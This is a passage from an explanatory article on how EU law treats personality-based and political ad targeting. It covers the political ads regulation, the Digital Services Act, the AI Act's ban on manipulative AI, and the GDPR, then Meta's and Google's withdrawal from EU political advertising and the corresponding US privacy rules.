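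Estimating personality from Likes would be much harder to justify. A party can't use data obtained from third parties, and a person's Likes usually include pages about politics, religion or health. Under the regulation's preamble, sensitive information inferred from ordinary data also counts as sensitive, whether or not the inference is correct and whatever the sender calls the category. An "openness" score that in practice sorted voters into liberals and conservatives might therefore break the rules.

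Regulators have not settled how to distinguish permissible personalisation from prohibited profiling. Before a meeting in March 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was still preparing guidelines on Article 18. In its discussion paper, the Board asked campaigners and companies how they make the distinction (EDPB, 2026).

Parties can still write to their own members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, but they lose this exemption if they use personal data to choose who gets which message. Article 19 requires senders that target political ads to disclose the groups they aimed at, the kinds of data they used, their reasons and any use of AI. The popup studies suggest that these disclosures will do little to weaken an ad's appeal to its reader. They should be more useful to journalists and rival parties, who can check what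 other voters saw. A public database of political ads opened as a pilot on 12 October 2026, but its use is voluntary for now, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

The Digital Services Act covers commercial ads as well. Article 26 bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, and Article 28 bans them from showing minors ads based on profiling. Neither article mentions personality, so a platform could still let a cosmetics company reach adult fans of "Stargate", as in the beauty campaign, but not fans of a church or a cancer support group. These bans don't cover a company's emails or a shop's own website.

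A regulator has already ruled on ads targeted using proxies for political opinions. In 2023, the privacy group noyb complained about the European Commission's ads for a law that critics call "chat control", which would require companies to scan messages for child abuse material. TechRadar's *Targeting citizens based on their political views is illegal* (2024) reports that the ads avoided people interested in keywords such as "Brexit", "Marine Le Pen" and "Christian". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that this was illegal processing of people's political views. It issued only a reprimand because the Commission had already stopped, according to Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024).

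Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI that harmfully exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Personality traits such as neuroticism are not on that list, and the preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A chatbot that adopts a lively tone to sell phones to extraverts is therefore very unlikely to break the law, but one that finds people in debt and pushes them to gamble might.

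| Law | Inferred personality | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2024/900 (political ads) | Allowed only with the person's own data and separate consent, and never from sensitive data | Same conditions for a phone's location; none for posters or local newspaper ads |
| Digital Services Act (ads on platforms) | Allowed for adults unless the profile uses sensitive data | Allowed for adults unless it reveals something sensitive, such as visits to a clinic |
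| AI Act (AI systems) | Banned only if the technique is manipulative and seriously harmful | Same test |

The EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR, also applies to both kinds of targeting whenever they use personal data, so a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data, even when these three laws allow the ad.

In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would restrict unfair personalised ads and prices that target minors or take advantage of sensitive data, as EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and the Council still have to debate it.

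### The platforms' withdrawal

Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google also left the market. Both companies went much further than the law required, since they could have kept selling political ads that used no personal data. As a result, parties lost ads aimed at a whole region or at everyone, as well as ads aimed at a personality.

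Who Targets Me, which monitors political ads, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that the withdrawal helped Germany's far-right party, the AfD. German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD spent 2.75% of this, about €385,000, and the Greens spent around ten times as much. The ban therefore took more from the AfD's rivals, while feeds that reward emotional posts remained. Who Targets Me thinks the EU should have required transparency without restricting targeting. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, Ingo Dachwitz instead blames the companies, accusing them of banning the ads out of calculation when they could have followed the rules.

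The spending figures show who lost the most advertising, but not how many votes it would have won. Those votes may have been few, since political ads have had small effects in experiments. Who Targets Me also found that a few hundred ads mentioning the main parties had got past Meta's checks despite the ban, though few people saw them and very few came from official campaigns.

### The United States

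Meta still sells political ads outside the EU, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta to stop political advertising in the EU from October* (2025). American campaigns can therefore use a tool that European parties have lost, and they have more data to use with it. Dobber and colleagues explain that European privacy rules make it harder for parties to buy information about people, and that most European countries don't give parties access to voter registration records.

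No US federal law requires separate consent for political targeting. The FTC can act against companies that deceive people, but its case against Cambridge Analytica concerned false promises about data rather than personality profiling.

Some states have their own privacy laws. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences about someone's "psychological trends" as personal information, but it gives stronger protection to precise location because it classes that as sensitive. A Californian can therefore tell a shop to limit its use of her phone's exact location, but has no equivalent right to limit its use of an estimate that she is anxious. The act covers businesses but generally not political campaigns.
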